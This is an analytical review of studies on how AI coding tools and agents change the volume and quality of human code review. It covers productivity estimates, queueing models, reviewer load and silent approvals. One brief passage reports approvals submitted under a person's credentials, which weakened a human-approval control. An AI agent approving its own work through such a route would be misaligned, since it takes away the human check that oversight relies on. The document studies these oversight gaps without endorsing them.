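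Much of the extra time is waiting, which delays the author but takes no effort from the reviewer. Active review time presumably also includes pauses while the author makes corrections. If it measured only the reviewers' work, total review labour would have more than doubled, because there were also more pull requests, but Chen and Stratton estimate that it rose by 43.4%. An engineer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and five reviewing would now spend about 15.5 hours coding and just over seven reviewing.

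Review labour and lines of code rose by almost the same percentage, so engineers seem to spend about as much effort reviewing each line as before. The extra checking therefore comes mainly from the larger amount of code. Each change also gets more comments, which suggests that reviewers find more to question, and the August version of the paper reports that a larger share of changes needed revision. AI reviewers, which 79.1% of the firms have adopted, may have written some of the additional comments, but people still write most comments and do most reviews.

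The total amount of checking has probably risen by more than 43.4%. An engineer who works with an agent reads and corrects its code before she submits it, and pull request records would presumably show that time as coding. A colleague then checks the same code.

Firms do not seem to have hired many people to do this checking. In the August version, agents had no significant effect on employment. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for the number of engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. New staff would also take time to become useful reviewers, because engineers mostly review code they already know.

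The estimated effects grew between the August and November versions. The August version covers 718 firms up to March 2026 and finds that agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, with no significant gain in resolved issues. It ruled out a gain in resolved issues of more than 12%, but the November estimate is 13.7%. Better agents or the change in the sample of firms could explain the difference. In August, Chen and Stratton also checked whether engineers were resolving larger issues, which a simple count would miss. They predicted how long each issue would take and found no change in the average predicted time.

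AI assistants that only suggest code had much smaller effects. In the August version, they raised lines of code by 12% and pull requests by 5%, but neither increase was statistically significant. Much of the evidence that AI reduces novices' need for help comes from this kind of assistant, which adds little finished work.

The result for bug reports is mildly reassuring. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to AI by approving code without reading it properly, but he withdrew the claim after reading the study. He still cautions that the firms studied pay for engineering analytics, so they are probably more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on serious failures in live software, which matter more than the number of bug reports.

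Other data also show slower reviews. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers by Faros AI, another analytics company. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but reviews took 91% longer and the teams completed only 21% more tasks. These teams may have differed from the others in ways besides AI use, so the comparison is weaker evidence of cause than Chen and Stratton's. Reviews at Meta also slowed as the number of changes grew.

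### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, such as the original Copilot, suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code run on a developer's computer, edit files and run tests while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as the remote version of OpenAI's Codex, work on a task alone and submit a pull request at the end.

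Developers are more likely to try a new tool when they are busy, so a simple comparison of their output before and after would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been similarly active in the preceding weeks. They went back a year because developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. They compared the two developers' weekly output for up to 30 weeks after adoption. Their preferred estimates come from weeks 21 to 30, after the initial burst of experimentation.

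In a test of the method on two tools without AI, a paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on the number of commits (saved sets of code changes), while Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised commits by 23%. Interactive agents raised them by 109%. Developers' busy periods may therefore explain some of the measured effect of AI, but probably not most of it.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
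|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The gains shrink at almost every step towards released software. When the separate effects are added up, a developer who adopts all three kinds of tool changes about 17 times as many lines of code and submits 2.5 times as many pull requests, but makes only 1.3 times as many releases. Autonomous agents raise pull requests more than commits because they create pull requests themselves. They cannot publish releases, so the study reports no effect of agents on releases.

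These percentages overstate the growth in total code because they give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two (a 100% gain) and another goes from 100 to 110 (a 10% gain), the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only about 11% more commits. Less active developers did gain more, with interactive agents raising commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

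The estimates for releases also rely on far fewer people, because Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had made a release before adoption. For Claude Code, the estimate for lines of code included 17,180 adopters, but the one for releases included only 2,800. The two effects may therefore differ partly because the two groups of developers differ. The effect on releases was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for GitHub's interactive agent and for Codex.

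### Why unlimited code would add so little

To explain the shrinkage, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as organizing commits into a pull request or deciding what to release. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, people still have to do the work in the later stages.

The effect of extra code then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, production needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so more of only one adds nothing. Above one, enough code could make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, so code and human effort are poor substitutes.

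If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

[w × A^(−3) + (1 − w)]^(−1/3),

where w is the weight of the earlier stage's output. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.

Suppose AI output and human effort have equal weights, so w = 0.5. Doubling AI output raises the total by only 21%, because [0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1.21. With unlimited AI output, the first term disappears and the total rises by 26%, because 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26. Doubling both AI output and human effort doubles the total.

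The paper's estimate gives the earlier stage a weight of 0.75. At that weight, doubling the earlier stage's output raises the next stage's output by 43%, and an unlimited increase raises it by 59%. But code must pass through five more stages before release, and the gain shrinks at each one. The table below applies the formula repeatedly, first to the 228% increase in code with autocomplete and then to an unlimited increase.

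| Stage | Measured gain with autocomplete | Model's prediction | Model's prediction with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

In the model, autocomplete already gives developers nearly all the extra releases that faster coding alone could produce. Further gains would require more human effort at the later stages, or AI that helps with those stages too.

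The model fits autocomplete fairly well, but this is weak evidence for the model because Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity and the weight to match these same five measured gains. They also describe the model as highly stylized. It keeps human effort at each stage fixed, whereas the firms in Chen and Stratton's study moved labour from coding to review.

The limit also depends on what the AI can do. Demirer and colleagues used the autocomplete figures to predict the gains from interactive agents if they, too, helped only with writing code. The actual gains in files, commits and pull requests were much larger, presumably because agents also help with later stages. As AI takes over more of those stages, faster coding should lead to more releases.

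Chen and Stratton use their model to simulate the next five years, and the results again depend on the slower stage. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 (about 10% a year) and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4% (about 35% a year). These figures depend on assumptions about how coding and review will develop, so they are more useful for estimating the potential benefit of faster review than as forecasts.

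They also assume that faster review is still effective. A company could speed up review by making changes smaller and tests better, or by approving more changes without reading them. Woodruff points out that the time to approval falls in both cases, so a manager who looks only at that number cannot tell them apart.

### Other reasons why extra code may not reach users

The shrinkage that Demirer and colleagues found is consistent with a shortage of review time but does not prove one, because review is only one of several human stages between writing code and releasing it. People also have to decide what to build, combine changes, test the result and choose when to publish it. A summary by MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, describes later stages held up by manual decision-making, which covers much more than code review.

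The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output. If a team publishes a new version every month, AI could double the number of features in each version without increasing the number of releases, even if the team's reviewers had plenty of time.

Low-value code would produce the same pattern. Suppose AI makes it so easy to try ideas that a developer starts ten projects instead of one and abandons nine. She writes ten times as much code and publishes no more than before, but nobody has delayed her work. Agents also tend to write longer code for the same task, which adds lines but nothing useful. Some shrinkage appears even with the two non-AI tools, although their effects are much smaller at every stage.

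Data from app stores suggest that low value is part of the explanation. Demirer and colleagues report that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. They measured use by counting the ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and this total did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. A shortage of reviewers cannot explain why people ignore apps that developers have already published. The apps may not be worth using, or users may have too little time to find and try them, and the study does not show which.

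Chen and Stratton measured review directly, so their results are better evidence about it. Woodruff attributes the gap between the 35.7% rise in pull requests and the 13.7% rise in resolved issues to reviewers catching problems and sending code back. That probably explains some of the gap, since reviewers made more comments. But engineers may also have submitted several pull requests for one issue, or written code for tasks that nobody had listed. The study is good evidence that agents increased the amount of checking, but weaker evidence that checking explains the whole gap.

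### Fewer questions and more reviews

The evidence that AI helps novices solve problems by themselves is consistent with an increase in review. A worker asks questions when she knows she is stuck, but the number of reviews depends on how much work she finishes. When AI gets her past a problem, she no longer needs to ask about it and may submit another pull request for review.

Suppose a novice programmer asks a senior colleague ten questions a week, which take 15 minutes each to answer, and submits ten pull requests, which take half an hour each to review. The senior colleague spends 2.5 hours on questions and five on reviews, or 7.5 hours in total. Now suppose AI halves the number of questions, and review labour rises by the 43.4% that Chen and Stratton estimate. She then spends 1.25 hours on questions and about 7.2 on reviews, or roughly 8.4 in total, which is almost an hour a week more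 than before.

The result depends on how long the questions originally took. If each had taken half an hour, her total would have fallen slightly, from ten hours to about 9.7. Experts in jobs with many difficult questions and little formal review could therefore save a lot of time, while experts who review every piece of work could lose some.

This may explain why studies of different jobs seem to disagree. Managers in the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reviewed few chats, so no backlog of approvals built up when workers got faster. Software firms, by contrast, usually require a colleague to approve each change.

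Neither of the two large studies can show whether experts' total workload rose. Jellyfish's data omit questions that engineers ask in person or by chat, so a fall in questions could have offset some of the extra review. Demirer and colleagues point out that their hierarchy consists of stages of production, whereas Garicano's consists of people with different amounts of knowledge. A pull request can go to either another novice or an expert. If novices review one another's AI-assisted code, total checking can rise while experts answer fewer questions and review no more than before.

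## Does the checking fall on senior staff?

Chen and Stratton estimate a 43.4% rise in total review labour, but this figure does not show who does the extra work. People who worry about overloaded experts often claim that total review rises, that a few people do most of it, and that those people are senior, but each of these can be true without the others.

Suppose a team of ten spends 50 hours a week on review, five hours each, and AI raises the total to about 72. If the team shares the work equally, everyone reviews for about seven hours. If all the extra work goes to two people, they review for about 16 hours each and the others still do five. Those two may be the team's most senior engineers or recent hires who wrote the part of the program that everyone is now changing.

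To measure the total amount of reviewing, researchers need the number of reviews or the hours spent on them, before and after AI. To measure concentration, they need each person's review load, and they have to check whether the busiest reviewers' share has grown, because a few people may have done most of the reviewing before AI too. To test the claim about seniority, they also need each reviewer's rank, experience or time at the firm. Rank is usually found only in an employer's staff records, not on GitHub.

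### What core developers did after Copilot

The most direct evidence on whether checking falls on senior staff comes from open-source projects that Microsoft owns. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied the early test version of Copilot, which GitHub launched in June 2021. GitHub endorsed it for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not for others such as Java and C++. The researchers compared contributors who worked in the two sets of languages from July 2020 to July 2022. They could not see who used Copilot, so they chose projects owned by Microsoft, whose employees were among the few people with early access.

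Of 1,699 contributors, the quarter with the most commits before the launch counted as "core" and the rest as "peripheral".

| Contributors, by earlier commits | Commits | Pull requests submitted | Pull requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0%, not significant |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9%, borderline | +1.2%, not significant |
| Third quarter | −3.7%, not significant | +3.8%, not significant | −0.7%, not significant |
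| Most active quarter (core) | −19% | +6.7%, not significant | +6.5%, borderline |

Pull requests also needed slightly more correction. In projects that used the endorsed languages, authors added 2.4% more commits after submission for a given number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people write more code and left a shrinking group of experts to review and repair it.

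The results support a weaker conclusion. Core contributors reviewed about 166 pull requests a year before Copilot, so the estimated increase is roughly ten a year. The data are compatible with anything from a 1% fall to a 14% rise. Even an increase of exactly the estimated size would hardly change how concentrated review is. If core contributors did 80% of all reviews before and everyone else did the same number as before, the core contributors' share would rise to 81%. There is stronger evidence that core contributors spread their reviews over more projects, about 5% more on average.

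The extra reviews also cannot explain the fall in core contributors' own coding. Core contributors made an estimated 164 fewer commits a year, and ten reviews do not take that much time. They did not submit significantly fewer pull requests, so some may have packed their work into fewer commits. Another likely cause is regression to the mean. People at the top of a ranking have often just had an unusually busy year and do less in the next, while people at the bottom tend to do more. If the study compares all four groups with the same control group, as it appears to, this effect would produce the steady slide from +43.5% to −19% even if Copilot had no effect. It would probably lower core contributors' reviews too, so it does not explain why those rose.

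Hoffmann and colleagues found that maintainers with free access to Copilot reviewed fewer pull requests. Both results can be right, because a maintainer who gets a better coding tool may choose to write more code, while other people with such tools may send her more code to review.

Volunteer projects are also an imperfect guide to firms. Nobody can order a volunteer to review, so the work tends to fall on whoever cares most about the project. A firm can assign reviews to other staff, limit the number of changes or hire more reviewers. Microsoft's projects are in between, because its employees work on them alongside outsiders. The 2021 version of Copilot only suggested code, so today's agents probably create much more review work than this study could detect.

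The definition of "core" is based on activity, not rank, so a prolific engineer in her second year would count as core and a senior architect who rarely writes code as peripheral. The study therefore provides some evidence about how concentrated the checking is, but little about whether it falls on senior staff.

### Heavy reviewers at one large company

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 and interviewed 24 others. The median survey respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week. Among respondents, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier.

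To find people with heavy review loads, Newman and colleagues recruited 17 of their 24 interviewees from the most active reviewers in two large code repositories. The interviewees had a median of 14 years' professional experience, compared with 10 among survey respondents. This suggests that heavy reviewers are somewhat more experienced than their colleagues. But the comparison is between a small group of volunteers and a large sample, and it does not show whether AI widened the gap.

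The interviewees also described a worse situation than the survey respondents did, complaining that authors repeated the same mistakes and mishandled their comments. In the survey, only 24% of respondents said authors failed to address their comments more often than before AI, while 31% said this happened less often. Newman and colleagues suggest that people who review the most may run into careless authors more often. If so, the survey average understates how hard the job has become for the busiest reviewers. Another possible explanation is that one of the two repositories contained a lot of old code, which AI tools handle badly.

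### Familiarity may be scarcer than rank

Chen and Stratton found that engineers mostly review code they already know. The shortage may therefore be of people who know a particular part of a firm's software, whatever their rank. The online retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied usually chose one reviewer of each critical change for this knowledge.

One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that subtly wrong changes come from people who lack experience with the code, such as junior engineers or partners from other teams. A senior engineer from another team may be as likely as a novice to miss that a change breaks something elsewhere.

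Suppose a team receives 30 changes to its billing code each week. Reviewing a change takes 20 minutes for an engineer who knows the code and an hour for one who doesn't. If only one engineer knows it and she does all the reviews, she spends ten hours a week on them. If a senior colleague who has never worked on billing takes half of them, she saves five hours but he spends 15, so the team's total doubles to 20 hours. If he learns the billing code first, they each spend five hours.

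A firm that is short of senior people should hire or promote more of them. But if it is short of people who know the billing code, a new senior hire will be slow at first, and the firm would do better to have a second engineer work on billing or to record what the engineer who knows it has learned. In the survey, 40% of respondents had used or seen efforts to document unwritten knowledge, and 19% chose this as one of the two most helpful measures. AI may also help people learn unfamiliar code. Among respondents who described how they used AI for review, 79% used it to understand a change, and interviewees did so more often in parts of the code they did not know.

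One common way of coping could leave fewer people familiar with each part of the code. About 30% of respondents had narrowed the part they reviewed, and those who did so rated it among the most helpful ways to manage their attention. Each reviewer then works faster, but the load on each specialist is harder to share.

Reviewers also use what they know about the author. One interviewee used to review reliable colleagues' code less rigorously, but now checks every change as carefully as an intern's work, because they can no longer tell how much of the code the author wrote or understood. In this case, AI adds work even for a reviewer who knows the code and the colleague.

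Experience still matters for some of the work. In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Knowing the billing code helps a reviewer see whether a change will break it, but she may need a broader view of the company's products to judge whether the change is worth making. Long-serving engineers have usually worked on more of the code as well, so the effects of rank and familiarity are hard to separate. A study could separate them by comparing senior reviewers of unfamiliar code with junior reviewers of code they wrote.

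### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, news outlets reported that Amazon had decided to route AI-assisted work through senior staff, which Amazon denies. Its shopping site had failed several times within a week, once for nearly six hours. According to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to approve any AI-assisted changes.

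Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the newspaper also saw two versions of a document for the meeting where staff were to discuss the failures. The first version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

Amazon responded in a blog post that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon also said junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

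Amazon does seem to have planned some extra checks. According to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents, Treadwell announced temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. This policy would depend on the system's importance, not the author's rank, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial. The note about senior approval may have described a plan that Amazon never carried out. Without the note itself or records of later approvals, the case does not show that Amazon's senior engineers have had more AI work to check.

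Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight others who each submit five AI-assisted changes a week. If only the seniors may approve these 40 changes and each approval takes half an hour, each senior spends ten hours a week on approvals. If all ten engineers share the work, each spends two hours. Amazon chose the second kind of rule after an earlier incident at AWS, its cloud-computing business, when it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

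Review by a senior engineer might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool. A senior engineer could have approved the same action without knowing that the wiki was out of date, while a junior engineer who had recently worked on the system might have spotted the problem. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance.

### Does experience make people better at checking AI?

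Firms would have good reason to send AI work to experienced people if those people checked it better. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied developers who used the agent in Cursor, an AI coding tool. Organizations merged 39% more pull requests after they got the agent, according to a summary by Plushcap. Developers accepted agent-written code at a 6% higher rate for each standard deviation of additional experience. For example, if developers with average experience accepted 50% of the agent's code, those one standard deviation above would accept about 53%.

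Experienced developers may accept more of the agent's code because they give it better instructions. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that they were 1.6 percentage points more likely, per standard deviation of experience, to ask for a plan before any code, and that people who planned first accepted more of the agent's code. Experienced developers may also recognize good code faster, or trust the agent too much. The acceptance rate doesn't measure how much of the accepted code was wrong, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Sarkar's results also concern people who check their own agent's work, which is easier than checking a colleague's because they know what they asked for.

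Less experienced programmers seem to use AI more, according to *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), by Daniotti and colleagues, which also estimates that AI wrote about 30% of US developers' new code functions at the end of 2024. Some users barely check the code AI writes. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe of practitioners' accounts of "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and let AI write the program. Many of these users skipped tests, accepted the code with few changes or asked the AI to check itself.

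These findings suggest how checking could move to senior staff. The people who rely on AI most may be the least able to judge its code, so someone else has to check it. But none of these findings measure the reviews that senior people actually do. DX, a newsletter on developer productivity, similarly hypothesizes that juniors adopt AI earlier while seniors gain more from it because they recognize its failures faster. When a reader asked whether the gap between senior and junior reviewers was widening, its author replied that research on differences by tenure was still inconclusive.

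### Who else can do the checking

Authors can check their own AI-assisted work, by hand or with an AI tool, before they ask for a review. Newman and colleagues' respondents rated expecting authors to do this as the most helpful of the measures that teams and organizations had tried. About 41% had used or seen this measure, and 27% placed it among their top two. These ratings are opinions about what helps, not measurements of time saved.

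Self-review works only if authors understand what they submit. About 49% of respondents said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. Such an author can still save the reviewer some time by running tests and splitting up an oversized change, but she cannot judge whether the design is right. However, 47% said that descriptions of changes now lacked necessary context less often, while only 20% said more often. This may be because AI tools write the descriptions.

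Giving authors or reviewers an AI checker may not be enough to reduce the load. Respondents who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues think overloaded reviewers may be turning to AI for help, which would explain the pattern even if AI didn't make it harder to keep up.

Junior staff can also check one another's work. Similarly, in one version of the economic model by Xu, Hou, Chen and Xie, workers check the AI's output. At the online retailer, 30% of reviews came from someone who had been at the firm no longer than the person whose work they were checking. But in Microsoft's open-source projects, the less active three quarters of contributors did not review noticeably more after Copilot arrived, even though the least active wrote much more code.

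A junior's check can be useful even if a senior still reviews the change. Suppose a junior spends 30 minutes on a first check, which shortens the senior's review from 30 minutes to 20. In wages alone, this saves money only if the senior costs more than three times as much per hour. But if changes are waiting for the senior, the firm may gain even when their wages are similar, because the senior can review three changes an hour instead of two. The junior also learns the code and may later be able to review some changes alone.

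Managers who return to technical work, like Block's planned "player-coaches", could also review code, but whether they relieve anyone depends on what they do with AI. Only 76% of the agent users in Sarkar's study were software engineers, according to RDEL, so other staff are already using agents to write code that someone has to check. A manager who uses an agent to write features adds to the code awaiting review, and one who has not read the team's code for years will review it slowly.

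Newman and colleagues interviewed an engineering manager who asks everyone on his team to run an AI review before they submit a change. He then runs the same review himself to see whether they did.

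## Do overloaded reviewers let errors through?

A reviewer with too much to read may miss errors whatever her rank, and a heavy load causes trouble well before she runs out of time. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random and reviews vary in length. The average wait before a review starts is then

u / (1 − u) review-lengths,

where u is the share of her reviewing hours in which she is busy, and a review-length is the time an average review takes.

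| Share of time busy | Average wait in review-lengths | Wait if a review takes half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.8 | 25 minutes |
| 70% | 2.3 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 hours |

If a reviewer is busy 45% of the time and her load doubles, she can still review everything. But authors wait 11 times as long, because most changes arrive while she is working on others.

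When a reviewer receives more work than she has time to check, the backlog keeps growing. Her organization then has to accept longer waits, less careful reading or some unread work.

Reading less carefully can be a sensible response to a queue. *Counting the Bandages* models how long a reviewer should look for an error. Suppose she needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one and ten minutes to fix it, while an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. She should check just long enough to let an error through in 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of outputs. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, that takes about nine minutes per output.

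The model leaves out queues, but they can be added by raising the cost of the reviewer's time. If other work is waiting, each of her minutes might cost the firm twice as much. She should then check each output for only about five minutes, and errors get through in 1.7% of outputs, twice as many as without the queue, even though she judges the AI correctly.

A firm can also save time by no longer checking an AI that is wrong less than 0.85% of the time. But to be 95% confident that the AI is that reliable, the firm would first have to check 352 outputs and find no errors.

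### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

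The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, up from almost none.

To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He and colleagues used the same method as Chen and Stratton, but compared individual developers instead of firms. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The median code change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Managers had the largest gain, about 86%, which added to the code awaiting review.

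More people were also submitting code, so the company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The table below shows what happened to 100 pull requests from before the target and to the corresponding 310 from after it.

| Type of review | Share before | Share in 2026 | Changes before, out of 100 | Changes in 2026, out of 310 |
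|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | About 50% | About 50% | 50 | About 150 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review, alone or with a person | About 19% | About 84% | 19 | 260 |

People wrote more substantive reviews in total than before, but they could not keep up with the volume of changes, and the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

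He et al. report that the load per reviewer doubled. That figure is all pull requests divided by the number of reviewers, but people no longer reviewed a third of the pull requests. If each reviewed change had as many reviewers as before, the number each reviewer handled rose by a factor of about 1.6. A few people reviewed far more than the median, but the study does not give their seniority.

Changes with a substantive review also took longer to finish. Before the rise in volume, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more changes skipped substantive review. The company thus had longer waits for substantive review, more approvals without comment and more changes that nobody read.

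### What flat reverts can show

Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that in the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The increase in bug fixes therefore seems to reflect more activity overall rather than repairs to AI code.

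He and colleagues read these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company may have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes, and the growing volume of changes dilutes the share of reverts. Counting reverts and quick fixes also misses many defects, production incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

The number of reverts can also rise a lot while their share of all changes stays flat. If 2% of changes were reverts both before and after, the company would have gone from two reverts to about six in the time it used to take to make 100 changes. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times with heavy AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without data from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones from AI.

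### How many faults might escape

The study did not count escaped faults, but its review figures can illustrate how many might get through. This illustration assumes that 5% of changes are faulty, that substantive review catches 60% of the faults, and that silent approvals catch none. It leaves out automated review for now.

| | Before | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 310 |
| Faulty changes | 5 | 15.5 |
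| Faults that substantive review catches | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Faults that escape | 3.8 | 13.5 |
| Escaped faults per 100 changes | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The number of escaped faults per change rises only a little, while the total rises about 3.5 times, mostly because there are more changes. Even if reviewers had still commented on 39% of changes, 11.9 faults would have escaped.

Automated review would have to catch about 12% of the 13.5 faults to bring the rate per change back to its old level, and about 72% to bring the total back to 3.8. Since it covers only 84% of changes, it would have to catch about 15% of the faults in those changes to meet the first target, or about 85% to meet the second.

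These requirements would be the same if more or fewer than 5% of changes were faulty. But if substantive review catches only 30% of faults instead of 60%, the requirement for the rate becomes 6% and the requirement for the total becomes 70%. A mediocre AI reviewer could meet the first. The second is much harder to meet, since Litvak (2026) found in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that single AI systems caught between 30 and 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers.

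Whether the error rate or the total number of errors matters depends on who bears the harm. A manager who tracks the share of bad changes would see a slight decline in quality, but customers could encounter more than three times as many faults. In a similar example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications to a public agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

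### Why other firms' reviews became more thorough

Chen and Stratton's results are more reassuring. At the firms they studied, review labour grew about as fast as the amount of code, reviewers took longer and commented more, and bug reports did not rise.

The size of the increase probably explains much of the difference. Chen and Stratton estimate that agents raised pull requests by 35.7%, while total volume tripled at the company He and colleagues studied. Suppose reviewers are busy 60% of the time, so a change waits 1.5 times as long as a review takes. With 35.7% more changes, reviewers are busy about 81% of the time and the wait rises to 4.4 times the length of a review. The firm can fix this by moving some hours from coding to review. If the load per reviewer doubled instead, reviewers would have to be busy 120% of the time, so the firm would have to find many more reviewers or review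 less.

The company also had an unusual incentive to review less, because its target counted merged pull requests. Careful review slowed progress towards that target, and finding faults didn't count towards it. Chen and Stratton's figures are averages over hundreds of firms, and some of those firms may have had similar results to this company without changing the average much.

A company's reviewers can also discuss a smaller share of changes but spend more time on each one and review it more thoroughly. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code.

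If overloaded reviewers comment on fewer changes, the average number of comments per discussed change can rise even as oversight gets worse. Suppose reviewers used to write two comments on each of 40 changes out of every 100, and now write three on each of 20. Comments per discussed change have risen from two to three, but total comments per 100 changes have fallen from 80 to 60. A firm needs both figures to know whether its reviews have improved.

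The flat bug reports and flat reverts are also compatible. Thorough review may have kept bugs from increasing at Chen and Stratton's firms, and automated review may have made up for thinner human review at He and colleagues' company. In both cases, people may also have missed some faults or not yet reported them.

### What a silent approval means

Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read it carefully, so it helps to look at what they approve. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI-written pull requests that received no comments or discussion. Projects merged many that made the code substantially more complex and added quality problems. Accepted and rejected changes were also much alike in complexity, quality problems and security weaknesses. If reviewers had been screening for these, the accepted changes should have been better. Reviewers may have been judging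 something else, such as whether the project needed the feature.

An approval may not come from the person it names. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where code approvals were submitted under a person's credentials, which weakened a control that relied on human approval. A company that counts approvals from human accounts may therefore overestimate how much its staff review.

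Many AI-written changes in public projects also have no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents. But the paper counts a silent approval as no review, and the figure means little without a comparison. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'.

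People did comment differently on agents' pull requests. About 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human authors' pull requests. Excluding these instructions and automation commands, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 pull requests from agents and 74 per 100 from human authors. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks", and the comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. The difference suggests that people discussed agents' work less, but it does not establish that reviewers missed more errors. The paper warns against treating the results as definitive evidence of reduced oversight.

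Reviewers may also change their habits as they see more AI work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The researchers also sorted all the reviews into ten groups by how many the reviewer had already done. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, and comments per review fell by 22%.

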